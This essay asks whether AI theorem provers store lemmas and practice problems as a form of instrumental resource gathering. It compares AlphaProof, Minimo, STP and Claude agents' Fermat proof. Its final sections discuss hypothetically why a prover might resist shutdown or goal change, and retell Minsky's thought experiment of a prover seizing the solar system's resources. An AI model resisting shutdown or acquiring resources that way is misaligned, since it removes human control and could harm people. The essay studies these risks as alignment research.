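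Better language models are a less convincing explanation. LEGO-Prover originally ran on ChatGPT models from 2023, and DreamProver's experiments used models from 2025 and 2026. A newer model might be better at recognising when an old lemma applies. But a DreamProver variant that used the same recent model as the full system, with retrieval similar to LEGO-Prover's, proved only six more theorems than the version with no library.

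Premise 2 therefore holds for some explicit lemma libraries and fails for others. It has the best support where targets come from one narrow area and the system selects lemmas with several theorems in mind. Premise 3 holds much more widely, because all these systems store lemmas beyond what the current target needs. However, a larger library isn't necessarily more useful. LEGO-Prover stored about 145 times as many lemmas as DreamProver's three libraries combined, and almost none of them helped more than once. Under Omohundro's resource balance principle, a rational prover would stop adding lemmas once its time is better spent on the target. DreamProver roughly approximates this with a limit on library size and a rule for forgetting lemmas. LEGO-Prover's evolver has no such rule and kept producing variants that LEGO-Prover's proofs seldom used.

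## AlphaProof and self-play provers: practice problems as a resource

DreamCoder, LEGO-Prover and their successors keep functions or lemmas that anyone can read. A prover can also improve without keeping any. Suppose a prover working on Euclid's theorem first tries an easy variant, that some prime is larger than 5. It calculates 5! + 1 = 121 and finds the prime factor 11, which proves the variant. Training its neural network on this proof makes the network more likely to suggest n! + 1 for the general theorem, where n can be any number.

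The proof of Euclid's theorem needs the lemma about prime factors but never uses the number 121, so it would still be complete without the practice problem. The practice problem changes only the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Whether such practice counts as gathering a resource depends on whether the system keeps the new weights and how many later targets they help with.

### How AlphaProof trained

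AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, practised for weeks before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that a language model first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, puts the number of resulting formal statements at 80 million. Some translations were wrong, but Lemmata's blog post *alphaproof and the imo* points out that this hardly mattered, because AlphaProof could still practise on a statement that differed from the original problem.

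AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements. Its network suggests tactics and estimates how promising the current proof state is, and a tree search uses both to decide which line of argument to extend. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, AlphaProof trained on it, which made similar steps more likely in later searches. The method comes from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system that learned chess and Go through self-play.

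All this happened before anyone gave AlphaProof a contest problem, so none of it served a current target. AlphaProof was accumulating skill, much as other provers accumulate lemmas.

### Practising on variants of one target

Broad practice may not be enough for a very hard target. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019), an early proposal for self-play in theorem proving, uses the example of Goldbach's conjecture, which claims that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a prover trains on this conjecture and 100 theorems with known proofs. It will learn to prove the 100 theorems and then stop improving, because small improvements make no visible difference on Goldbach. It needs problems that are relevant to the conjecture but not too hard for its current ability.

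Given one of the most difficult problems, AlphaProof generates millions of variants as practice problems and trains on them while it is still trying to solve the original. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) calls this test-time reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem* (Rute, 2024) relays examples that Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind gave in a podcast: the same statement for even numbers only, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some bound.

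Most variants like these would make poor lemmas. A proof for even numbers might become half of a proof by cases, but a proof for numbers below 100 does little to prove a claim about all numbers. It is useful because it may show which approach works. Baba and colleagues made the same point about special cases that a prover tries out and never cites.

Rute also explains why training might use computing time better than more searching. When a prover makes many separate attempts, none of them benefits from the others. Even within one tree search, a branch can get stuck on a kind of subgoal that another branch has already struggled with. Storing solved subgoals helps only if exactly the same subgoal comes up again. Training is less exact than storing a lemma, but it also helps with similar subgoals, because it changes which steps the network suggests for all of them.

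At the Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only 5 of the 609 contestants solved. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. Kohli said that earlier approaches could not have solved these problems even with months of computing, and Rute infers that training on variants accounts for most of the improvement. The comparison with earlier approaches is weak evidence for that inference, because AlphaProof also had weeks of general training that earlier systems lacked.

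Lemmata's reading of AlphaProof's hardest solution suggests that a skilled prover may have little use for lemmas. The problem concerns an unknown function f that satisfies one of two equations for every pair of inputs. A person would typically prove general facts about f, such as that f(0) = 0 and that f never takes the same value twice, and use each to prove the next. As far as Lemmata could tell, AlphaProof worked through a very long series of cases without proving anything general about f. A proof of this kind contains almost nothing that a library could store for later use.

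### Whether the specialised network is kept

According to Lemmata, whose account draws on a talk by one of AlphaProof's developers, AlphaProof updates its weights after succeeding on variants of a problem, "but just for that problem". Each hard target would then get its own specialised network, and what the system learns from one target's variants would not carry over to the next.

In the investment condition, n is then zero, so the benefit on a single target has to justify the practice. The system carries nothing over from one target to the next, however many variants it solves. The weights from general training, by contrast, are used on every later target.

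The method does not require the specialised weights to be temporary. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), a thread among Lean users, Justin Asher suggests that applying the method to large language models would be a step towards continuous learning. A model that learned continuously would keep what it learned from each target, so practice for one target could help with others. But practice on one narrow problem could also make the model worse at something else.

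### Minimo: skill without a library

Minimo separates skill from lemmas almost completely, because its library never grows. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) gave it only the axioms of a subject (propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory) and a neural network with random weights. The network generates conjectures and guides the search for proofs. Because it starts untrained, a separate program restricts its output to well-formed statements.

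Minimo repeats the following cycle five times:

1. It writes 200 conjectures and searches for a proof of each, within a fixed limit.
2. It measures the difficulty of every statement it has proved by how improbable the current network considers the proof.
3. It labels the least probable 10% "hard", the most probable 50% "trivial" and the rest "easy".
4. It trains on the proofs and on the labelled statements, and then asks itself for more hard ones.

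As the network improves, proofs that were once improbable become routine, so the system has to find harder conjectures to get the same label. Conjectures it can't prove don't get the label.

Minimo proves only 10 to 20% of the conjectures in its initial batches. To learn from the rest, it collects whatever else it proved during the failed searches. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 will fail, but it may establish 2 + 1 = 3, and Minimo then trains as if 2 + 1 = 3 had been the goal. One search can supply hundreds of new true statements. Without this step, Minimo soon proposed only easy conjectures.

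In group theory, the average length of the proofs Minimo found for its own conjectures rose from 2.67 steps in the first round to 5 in the fourth. Poesia and colleagues also tested it on 35 theorems from a logic textbook and 10 levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches people to use Lean. Minimo improved steadily on both, although it trained only on its own conjectures. For example, only the final network could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 for all n and m, which requires induction on the right variable.

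So practice problems that a system sets for itself can help with targets that people choose. This supports a limited version of premise 2 for skill. The test included only 45 theorems, they used the same axioms as the practice problems, and the researchers picked ones that a prover could reasonably prove without lemmas.

That last restriction matters because Minimo starts every proof from the axioms. Poesia and colleagues regard this as one of its two main limitations, since proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer. They found that Minimo mostly made its conjectures harder by making them longer. Its hardest one in group theory, where e is the element that leaves others unchanged, was that for every g

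if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))

Multiplying by e does nothing, so both sides are simply e. The proof takes nine steps, but nobody would want the theorem.

The toy prover shows why practice cannot fully replace lemmas. It has 10 possible moves at each step, so a blind search for an 8-step proof has 10⁸ paths. If practice teaches it to rule out half of the moves at every step, the number of paths falls to 5⁸ = 390,625, nearly as large an improvement as the one from its lemma. But a 40-step proof still has 5⁴⁰ paths, or about 10²⁸. Lemmas can split a proof of that length into several short ones, which reduces the depth of the search, while practice reduces its breadth. This may be why DreamCoder needed both its network and its library to do well at drawing and tower building.

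The other limitation that Poesia and colleagues describe is that a large library would make Minimo's search very slow, so Minimo would have to learn which lemmas to consider as the library grew. Skill stored in a network's weights mostly avoids this slowdown, because the network takes about as long to suggest a step after training as before.

### STP and the barely provable conjecture

In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) start with a language model that can already write some Lean proofs. They want to improve on expert iteration, in which a prover trains on its own correct proofs and then tries again. Expert iteration soon stalls when the remaining problems are so hard that the prover finds almost no new proofs to learn from.

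STP therefore gives the language model a second role as a conjecturer. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes how the conjecturer receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related statement. The prover attempts these statements as well as the original ones. Its successes and failures are used to train the conjecturer to write statements that the prover can only just prove. Easier statements would teach the prover little, and harder ones would yield no proofs.

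This reward depends on a statement's difficulty, not on whether it is interesting. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) notes that STP's conjectures tend to cluster in a few topics even when the starting theorems are varied. STP also needs a hand-made elegance filter to remove needlessly complicated statements.

Although no later proof cites STP's practice problems, other systems have used them. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) draws on a collection of 3.26 million STP proofs. It used 500,000 of them to prepare a different prover for training, then trained both that prover and STP's own model on a random 10,000. With feedback from Lean on individual tactics, the extra training raised the STP model's score on miniF2F by up to 2.5 percentage points. This small gain suggests that practice problems can still help a model produced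 by the same process that generated them.

### How far the skill carries

LeanConjecturer examines in more detail what practice improves. Onda and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write variations on the theorems in 40 Mathlib files. Of the 12,289 conjectures it produced, 10,950 were valid Lean, 4,130 of those were new, and a standard automatic tactic failed to prove 3,776 of the new ones. The researchers then trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that writes Lean proofs, on 192 conjectures from one topology file, all about the interior and closure of sets (roughly, a set without its boundary and a set with its boundary added).

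They gave the model 128 attempts at each conjecture before and after training. Partway through, they added 121 conjectures about "semi-open" sets, a related concept. They also tested the model on 14 conjectures about "alpha-open" sets, which were not in the training data but have a definition built from the same two operations. Dividing the total number of successful attempts by 128 gives the number of problems the model would solve on average with one attempt at each:

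| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 192 practice conjectures, one attempt each | 18 | 41 |
| 192 practice conjectures, 128 attempts each | 47 | 50 |
| 14 alpha-open conjectures, one attempt each | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 14 alpha-open conjectures, 128 attempts each | 9 | 9 |

Training made the model much more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough attempts, but enabled it to solve only three more. Some of the 192 conjectures are false, so the maximum number it could prove is unknown. A library's power was defined earlier as the chance of proving a target within a fixed budget. By that measure, practice added a lot of power at a small budget and very little at a large one.

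Little of the gain carried over to alpha-open sets. Successful attempts more than doubled on the practice conjectures but rose by 15% on the alpha-open ones, and that improvement came only after the researchers had added the semi-open conjectures. Ten rounds of training on interiors and closures alone had raised successes on the practice problems by 60%, while the alpha-open results fell slightly, by an amount small enough to be chance. These figures are imprecise because there were only 14 test problems.

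AlphaProof practised on a far wider range of problems and gained a more general skill. Even so, its Olympiad solutions were all in algebra and number theory, and it solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. Lemmata suggests this may be because practice carries over poorly to subjects that are awkward to express in the formal language. One of the combinatorics problems asks for a strategy that gets a snail past hidden monsters on a grid, and DeepMind's team needed more than a day just to state it in Lean.

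### When self-play keeps growing

Chen and Li ask under what conditions a self-play prover would keep learning new theorems at an increasing rate. They count a prover as knowing a theorem if it succeeds in proving it with probability at least p. They treat theorems as points in a graph and link two of them if, for every prover of a given type, the chances of proving each differ by at most p/2. A prover that knows a theorem therefore has at least a p/2 chance of proving each neighbour. With p = 1/2, that is at least one chance in four, and ten attempts will produce a proof at least 94% of the time.

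The conjecturer moves from known theorems to random neighbours, the prover finds proofs of these, and training turns them into known theorems. The number of known theorems then grows exponentially if the graph is infinite and well connected. In the simplest version, this means that for some constant κ, at least a share 1/κ of the links from *any* finite set of theorems must lead out of the set. The share ε of theorems that the prover fails to learn in each round must also be below 1/(2κ²). After t rounds, the number of known theorems is at least a constant times

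((1 − ε)/(1 − 1/(2κ²)))²ᵗ

In an infinite tree where every theorem has four neighbours, at least half of the links from any finite set lead outside it, so κ is 2. If ε is 5%, the guaranteed number grows by about 18% per round, or tenfold in 14 rounds.

Suppose the theorems are 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3, 3 + 1 = 4 and so on, and each links only to the ones just before and after it. However many consecutive theorems a prover has, at most two links lead to new ones, so the condition fails. The conjecturer can add at most two statements per round.

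The exponential result also relies on the strong assumption that a fixed number of training examples is enough to reach the same accuracy, however widely the known theorems have spread. A real network of fixed size might need more and more examples, or forget old skills as it learned new ones.

Exponential growth would also be worth little if the new theorems were all like Minimo's equation about e. Chen and Li see the same problem in STP and Minimo, and they propose counting both the theorems a prover has learned and those within a few links of them. If two provers have each learned a million theorems, but one has learned only sums and the other some results from every field, the second could reach many more theorems with a little reasoning.

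Chen and Li's remedy is a conjecturer that looks a few steps ahead and favours neighbours that lead to different parts of the graph. Suppose there are five clusters of 1,000 theorems, and each theorem links to the other 999 in its cluster and to one in each of the other four. A random step leaves the cluster with a probability of 4/1,003, or about 0.4%. The improved conjecturer leaves with a probability of about 80%, because it treats the 999 neighbours in its own cluster as nearly interchangeable. Chen and Li prove a speed-up only for graphs with a regular structure like this one, but they think it plausible for other clustered graphs. For real theorems, they suggest training a second network to judge which statements lead to similar places.

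This measure of diversity is closer to instrumental convergence than STP's reward is. A prover scores highly if it is near many theorems, whichever of them it later has to prove, much as a state scores highly on Turner's measure of power if many goals are attainable from it. The diversity measure also has the same weakness, since it counts theorems that interest nobody as much as theorems people want proved.

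### Whether a practice problem is a resource

One objection to calling practice problems a resource is that the prover uses them only during training and never needs them again. The result is a better prover, which fits Bostrom's category of cognitive enhancement better than resource acquisition. Bostrom expects many agents to pursue both, so self-play might still be an example of instrumental convergence, but a different one from the example this comparison started with. The word "resource" also loses much of its meaning if it covers everything that makes an agent more capable.

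On the other side, Omohundro's chess robot had reason to pay for lessons, which would also help it only by making it a better player. Fuel is also a resource, although using it destroys it, and practice problems aren't used up at all. The STP proofs trained several provers, and any number of others could train on copies.

The second case is stronger for problems that a system or its developers keep. A collection of problems can be copied and used for many targets, so it counts as a resource in the same broad sense that lemmas do. A variant that AlphaProof generates for one target has instrumental value, but it is not part of a growing stock. The trained weights are the lasting product, and whether to call them a resource or an ability is largely a matter of wording, since either way they can raise the chance of proving later targets.

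Skills stored in a network's weights are harder to trace and share than lemmas in a library, however. One can count how often a lemma appears in later proofs, as Berlot-Attwell and colleagues did, but a network has no record of which practice problem led it to suggest a step. The only way to measure the benefit of practice is to test the prover on new targets with and without that practice. Two provers can also exchange lemmas one at a time, whereas the skills of two networks are hard to combine directly. The easiest way to transfer those skills is to share the practice problems and train again.

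A network's skill can also go out of date, as stored proofs do. When a Lean tactic changes, someone can often repair a stored proof by editing a line, but a network trained on the old tactic would keep producing it until further training corrected this.

Practice problems and lemma libraries differ most in the computing time they need. Storing a lemma that a prover has already proved takes almost none, while AlphaProof could spend days on variants of one problem. Many provers can use the same practice problems at once, but they can't share the processor time needed to work through them. A prover that improves mainly by practising could therefore use far more hardware than one that only stores its proofs.

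## Who decides to accumulate: the programmer, the training or the agent

AlphaProof generates millions of variants of a hard problem because its developers wrote a training loop that does so. The loop would run even if practicing on the variants had never helped. Premise 4 is that systems gather lemmas because lemmas are useful, not because a programmer ordered it, so AlphaProof's practice doesn't support the premise.

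Accumulation can come from the program, from training or from the agent's own choice. One way to tell these apart is to ask what would make it stop:

- If the program orders it, it stops when someone changes the code.
- If a training objective favours it, the system scored better in training when it accumulated, so training left it with a store or a habit of storing. It stops when the objective no longer rewards it.
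- If an agent chooses it, the agent expects to need the results. It stops when the agent learns that no more targets are coming.

Only a choice by the agent fully satisfies premise 4. Training is an intermediate case, because usefulness explains why the habit exists, but the system may keep the habit after it stops being useful. Similarly, a young squirrel buries nuts before it has lived through a winter. Squirrels evolved to do this because it helps them survive, but the squirrel doesn't have to expect hunger.

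Instructions in English, such as a prompt that tells a language model to write a more general version of a lemma, count as part of the program because they are orders, just as lines of code are.

| System | Source of the accumulation | What selects the contents |
|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | Training objective | The same objective |
| LEGO-Prover | Program | A language model with orders to write variants |
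| DreamProver | Program | A language model's proposals, then a count of past uses |
| ProofEvolve | Program | Nothing, since it keeps every subgoal it proves |
| AlphaProof | Program | Similarity to the current target |
| Minimo and STP | Program | Training that rewards statements of the right difficulty |

DreamCoder is a borderline case. Its programmers made it look for shared functions after every batch of tasks, but it stores nothing if the solutions have nothing in common, whereas LEGO-Prover's evolver would keep writing variants. In Minimo and STP, a trained network chooses which statements to try, but the loop starts a new batch regardless of what the network has learned. AlphaProof and STP's prover learn from whether they proved a statement, not from whether the proof helped with the next one, so this training doesn't reward preparing for later targets.

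None of these systems decides for itself whether to accumulate lemmas. A team of language-model agents that can decide what to prove next is a better candidate for making that choice.

### Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is larger than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It relies on much mathematics that Mathlib did not contain. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a five-year project to formalise the theorem in Lean. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents completed a Lean proof in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of the work with excerpts from the agents' reasoning.

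Earlier attempts had failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some progress at first but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia University lab whose members helped build the platform that fixed this, adds that the agents duplicated work. Some of what they wrote was still useful. Excluding automatically generated text, it makes up about 7% of the final proof, or roughly 700,000 lines.

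*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform of the same name that separates each statement from its proofs. An agent posts a "card" containing a statement in Lean and a description in ordinary language. Any agent can then submit a proof of the statement. The proof may import other cards, including ones that nobody has proved yet. Once all the imported statements have proofs, the platform marks the card that depends on them as proved too.

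One example is the theorem that if you pick more than half of the corners of an n-dimensional cube, at least one picked corner has √n or more picked neighbours. A short proof imports four statements, including Cauchy's interlace theorem, a textbook result about matrices. An agent can prove the interlace theorem without downloading or compiling anything about cubes. The cards and the links between them form a graph that shows every agent what remains to be done.

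Agents can also search the descriptions for results they could use. On the public platform, agents have instructions to search before they post a new statement, and contributors earn credit when other proofs import statements they proposed. The Fermat run had its own harness (the software that runs the model as a team of agents), so these instructions and rewards may not have applied. If they did, an agent that looked for earlier results was following instructions.

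People gave the agents little direction, and wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the target. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia built Prove2Me, occasionally sent short messages about priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". Jacobians are geometric objects associated with curves, and the proof needed some that Mathlib lacked. So at least one request to build something missing from the library came from a person.

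The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. On the evening of 17 August they proved the last open statement, completing the proof of the target. The team then recompiled everything outside the platform, and two independent checkers accepted the result. In all, the agents proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them. The proof files also contain about 533,000 smaller lemmas, and the whole proof has 13 million lines.

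### Why a high rate of use is not foresight

The final proof uses 97% of the theorems on the platform, but in LEGO-Prover's logs only about 6% of the library even appeared in the prompts for successful attempts. It might seem that the Claude agents knew in advance which lemmas they would need.

But agents that only ever post subgoals would get the same figure without any foresight. A card normally enters the graph because a proof of some other card needs it, so it ends up unused only if the agents abandon or replace that proof. If they never did, they would use 100% of their theorems. These agents sometimes did, and on the seventh day the number of theorems that the target depended on fell because they had rewired part of the graph.

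Preparing for later targets would lower the rate. Suppose the agents had proved 5,000 extra lemmas for other number theory theorems they expected to prove after Fermat's. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would not use those lemmas, so the rate would fall to 29,511 out of 35,300, or 84%. The proof actually left about 800 theorems unused, so at most that many could have been saved for later targets, and most of them may come from abandoned routes.

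Making a lemma more general than the target requires can also be a form of accumulation, which this count would miss. But a general lemma may still be there only to serve the current target. In the proof about cubes, one lemma covers any neighbour relation, not only Lean's standard graph type. Chen and colleagues explain that this form makes the lemma easier to apply to the picked corners of a cube.

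The Fermat agents mostly seem to have avoided generality they didn't need. On the fourth day, one of them examined a lemma about a wide class of curves and saw that its proof would require Ribet's level-lowering theorem, which was expected to take months. The particular curve in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem allowed a shortcut. About two weeks after the run, Claude compared the proof with Buzzard's project at Anthropic's request. It listed as a weakness that the proof establishes the major theorems, including Ribet's, only in the restricted forms the argument needs. Mathlib's maintainers would want the general versions.

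A rational agent might well have built no stock either, since the run had one target and n in the investment condition was therefore zero. Premise 4 is about what an agent does when it has reason to expect another target. Claude had no such reason, so the lack of a stock is weak evidence against the premise.

### Lemmas that other proofs could not import

The run did have many later *subgoals*, and preparing for those could have been worthwhile. Counting the import links in the released files would give a simple measure of how much the agents shared. If exactly one proof imported each theorem other than the target, there would be 29,510 links. Each link beyond that means a theorem was used in an additional proof.

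Most of what the agents proved is outside this graph. The 533,000 smaller lemmas, about 18 for each theorem, are local to their files. A proof on Prove2Me can import only cards, so no other proof could cite these lemmas by name. Claude found that about two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word. More than 300 files each contain a copy of the same basic lemma.

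Under the investment condition, this may not have been wasteful. For a lemma that the agents had already proved, the test is whether qs exceeds r. About 300 of 29,511 theorems needed the lemma, so q is roughly 1%. Posting it as a card would save effort overall only if each use saved about 100 times what the extra card added to the average search effort per theorem. A basic lemma may take only a few lines to write again, so s could be too small for that. A long lemma that 300 proofs needed would be a much stronger candidate for a card.

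About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the project. Long proofs rarely match by chance, so the agents probably pasted in earlier work when they needed it. This copying provides much of the benefit of a library without anyone deciding in advance to build one. An agent that can always find and copy an old proof loses little by not preparing, as does a patient prover that can always prove a lemma later.

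The copies make the proof harder to maintain, though. When the project moved to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, 26% of the files containing proofs of the 29,511 theorems changed, and 19% needed individual repair. If an update breaks a lemma that exists in 300 files, someone may have to repair it 300 times. An agent that expected the proof to be used for years would have had more reason to share its lemmas, but the agents' task was to finish the proof.

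### Earlier work that turned out to help

On the tenth day, an agent took over a step in the proof of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, one of the main ingredients of Wiles's argument. Another agent had estimated that the step would take weeks, but it took two hours and sixteen minutes. In an update, Claude attributed this mostly to a proof it had written on Friday, apparently two days earlier, which "already contained the hard representation theory in disguise".

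This is the timeline's clearest example of earlier work saving a lot of later work. But the words "in disguise" suggest that the agent did not write the earlier proof with this step in mind. If it had expected to need the representation theory again, it would have had a reason to state that part separately, where other agents could find it. The agent did well to recognise an old argument in a new problem, which LEGO-Prover rarely had occasion to do.

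The agents also chose routes that used existing results. Later that day, an agent set aside a difficult statement about modular curves and replaced it with an algebraic version because some of the facts it needed were already available. The agent also reported that another statement, which it had expected to be fairly hard, followed in a few lines from two proved lemmas and a construction from that afternoon, an approach a reviewing agent had suggested. In making such choices, agents treat proved lemmas as a means to an end. This supports the weaker claim that agents *draw on* a stock because it is useful, but it doesn't show that an agent built up a stock for that reason.

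In an excerpt from the ninth day, an agent working on a lemma about a finite group found what it called a beautiful route, which involved counting the zeros of a function on a circle. The platform lacked the theory needed for an exact count. The agent judged that building it would be too much work for this lemma and returned to its original plan. A general method for counting zeros could help with other problems, but the excerpt doesn't mention any other use for it.

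That omission is weak evidence. Claude chose most of the excerpts and picked important moments in the proof, so it could easily have left out discussions about whether to make a lemma more general. An agent can also consider later uses without writing about them. Even if an excerpt did mention later uses, Claude learned from a great deal of human writing and may simply be repeating the reasons that programmers give for writing general code.

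### What the size of the Riemann hypothesis proof measures

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines, about seven times as many as Mathlib. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the formal statement of the hypothesis and its proof are correct, as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independent programs had checked the proof.

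This was one of the largest collections of lemmas in existence, but its size was a poor measure of how much of it was useful. Five days after its release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two much shorter versions that prove the same results. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), one has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, and the other has about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, announced on 26 November that he had finished checking the 76,000-line version and that the checking programs had found no errors.

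Volunteers had earlier tried to shorten the original by deleting whatever the final theorem did not depend on. According to *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, they found that this could remove at most about 8% of the code, and their reduced version never compiled. The final theorem therefore depended on at least about 92% of the original, close to the figure for Fermat's Last Theorem, yet a proof less than a hundredth as long was possible. A proof can use lemmas that a shorter proof would not need, which is a further reason not to treat 97% use as a sign of good planning.

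Dividing a proof into lemmas usually makes it shorter, but in the proof Sernau worked on, the divisions had also hidden ways to shorten it. He expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, which put redundant steps from separate files side by side. He then looked for simplifications that cut across the original files and folded the result up again. Some parts also needed new arguments.

The compact version isn't necessarily the best library either. The volunteers found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the original, while the rest consisted of tools for it, including whole theories that Mathlib lacked. Some of those tools might help prove other theorems, even though a shorter proof of this one can do without them. The readable version, about four times as long as the compact one, might be more useful to later provers than either of the others. Licensing also affects reuse.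 Alpöge's version had no licence when he released it, whereas Sernau's licence lets anyone use and modify the code.

Measuring each version's power, as defined earlier, on new theorems in number theory could show which version is the most useful stock. It would not show whether Claude had put anything in the original for the sake of later theorems, because work left over from exploration can also turn out to be useful.

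### An experiment on expected need

An experiment on premise 4 has to change what an agent expects to need and keep everything else the same. Suppose an agent gets a target in number theory, a place to store lemmas and one budget of computing time for all its targets. Its instructions are to prove as many targets as it can, and they don't mention lemmas, libraries or generality. A separate file lists the later targets. Only this file and the rules for the store differ between versions of the experiment.

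The researchers would stop the agent before the second target and look at what it had stored. They could count the lemmas that the first proof does not use and check which of the others are more general than that proof requires. They could also measure how much computing time the agent spent on lemmas after finishing the first proof. This work can't help with the first target, so it is particularly good evidence of preparation.

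Comparing an agent that expects no further targets with one that expects 100 would not be enough. The second agent might store more because a long list makes it more thorough in general, or because it takes the list as a hint that the user wants a library. Two more versions would help to rule out these explanations. In one, the 100 later targets are about geometry and have little in common with the first. In the other, they are about number theory, but the agent knows that the store will be emptied before it starts on them.

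| What the agent expects | If it follows a fixed habit | If a long list makes it more thorough | If it stores lemmas for later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later targets | Usual amount | Little | Little |
| 100 in the same field | Usual amount | More | More |
| 100 in an unrelated field | Usual amount | More | Little |
| 100 in the same field, with the store emptied first | Usual amount | More | Little |

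The investment condition also predicts when the agent should begin to generalise. In the earlier example, generalising was worthwhile only if at least four more targets were coming, so an agent that perfectly estimated the work that generalising would add and save would generalise with four more targets to come but not with three. A real agent would be less exact, but it should still generalise more often as the list gets longer, and less often when the later targets have less in common with the first.

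The researchers would first have to check that a library helps this agent. The language model in the LILO experiments solved text-editing tasks just as well without one. If the agent can prove a lemma again almost as quickly as it can look it up, storing nothing is the right decision, and an empty store would not count against premise 4. The researchers could measure the possible gain by giving the agent a good library for the later targets.

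The experiment could be small. With 40 runs of each version, a rise from 20% to 50% in the share of agents that generalise a lemma would be about three times its standard error, so it would be hard to attribute to chance. If each run used half a million tokens, about as many as DreamProver generated for each inequality, all 160 runs would use 80 million, compared with the roughly six billion that the Fermat agents generated.

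The experiments on the provers described so far did not vary what a system expected to need. ProofEvolve's test with and without an emptied library comes closest, but the system saves every subgoal it proves in both versions, so the test measures whether stored lemmas help, not whether the system stores them for that reason. Chen and colleagues similarly note that their case studies cannot separate the effect of Prove2Me from that of better language models. Doing so would require keeping the model fixed and changing only the harness.

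Even if the agent behaved as the last column of the table predicts, training might have taught it to do so, but that would matter less than it does for a fixed habit. An agent that stores lemmas only when they will help, including in situations unlike those it trained on, does so because they are useful, which is all that Bostrom's thesis requires of a single agent. The thesis also requires agents with different final goals to behave alike, so the experiment would need to be repeated with other goals. For example, one agent might have to find the shortest proof of each target, and another might have to find counterexamples to false statements. If both stored general lemmas when they expected more work in the same field, and stopped when the lemmas could no longer help, that would be direct evidence of convergence on lemma gathering.

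## Whether accumulation is harmless in a closed domain

Suppose the experiment supported premise 4, and agents with several different goals all stored general lemmas when they expected more work in the same field. Mathematicians would probably be pleased. An agent that gathers energy or hardware leaves less for people and becomes harder to stop, but neither seems true of an agent that fills a folder with theorems. Whether the folder really is harmless depends on how closed the domain is. Closure has four parts, and a system can have some of them without the others:

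- Actions: everything the system can do is a step in mathematics, such as stating a lemma or applying a tactic.
- Goals: everything it tries to bring about is mathematical, such as a proof of the target.
- Knowledge: it has information about mathematics, but none about the computer it runs on or the people who use it.
- Effects: nothing it does makes a difference outside mathematics.

Minimo comes closest to having all four, since it can only write conjectures and search for proofs. LEGO-Prover's actions are almost as narrow, but the ChatGPT models it uses have broad knowledge outside mathematics. The Claude agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had a mathematical goal, but they had broad knowledge and could send queries over a network.

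### The argument for harmlessness

The argument starts from the fact that lemmas are not rival. However many a prover gathers, everyone else can have them too.

A prover that can only take proof steps cannot resist shutdown or a change of target, although it may have a reason to. Tarsney repeats the usual explanation that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, so staying alive helps with almost any goal. Keeping the goal helps too. A prover trying to settle a question about primes will probably never settle it if someone switches it off or gives it geometry instead. But the prover can't act on this reason if its only moves are tactics, because no sequence of tactics makes a shutdown less likely. Its best option is to continue the proof.

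The argument also relies on a library being useful to whoever holds it. If people switch off the prover that built a library, they still have the library. Accumulation may even make the prover easier to replace, because a weaker prover with the same library might do just as well.

These points don't address what people might do with the theorems. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the results make no difference outside mathematics. With that premise it looks sound, because gathering lemmas takes nothing from anyone, gives the prover no way to resist people, and leaves people with whatever it has gathered.

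### Minsky's machine

Whether accumulation is harmless depends on which parts of closure a system has, as a well-known thought experiment shows. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, reportedly suggested that a program designed to settle the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. In the version given by *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, the program turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process. The entry attributes the idea to Minsky only as a possibility.

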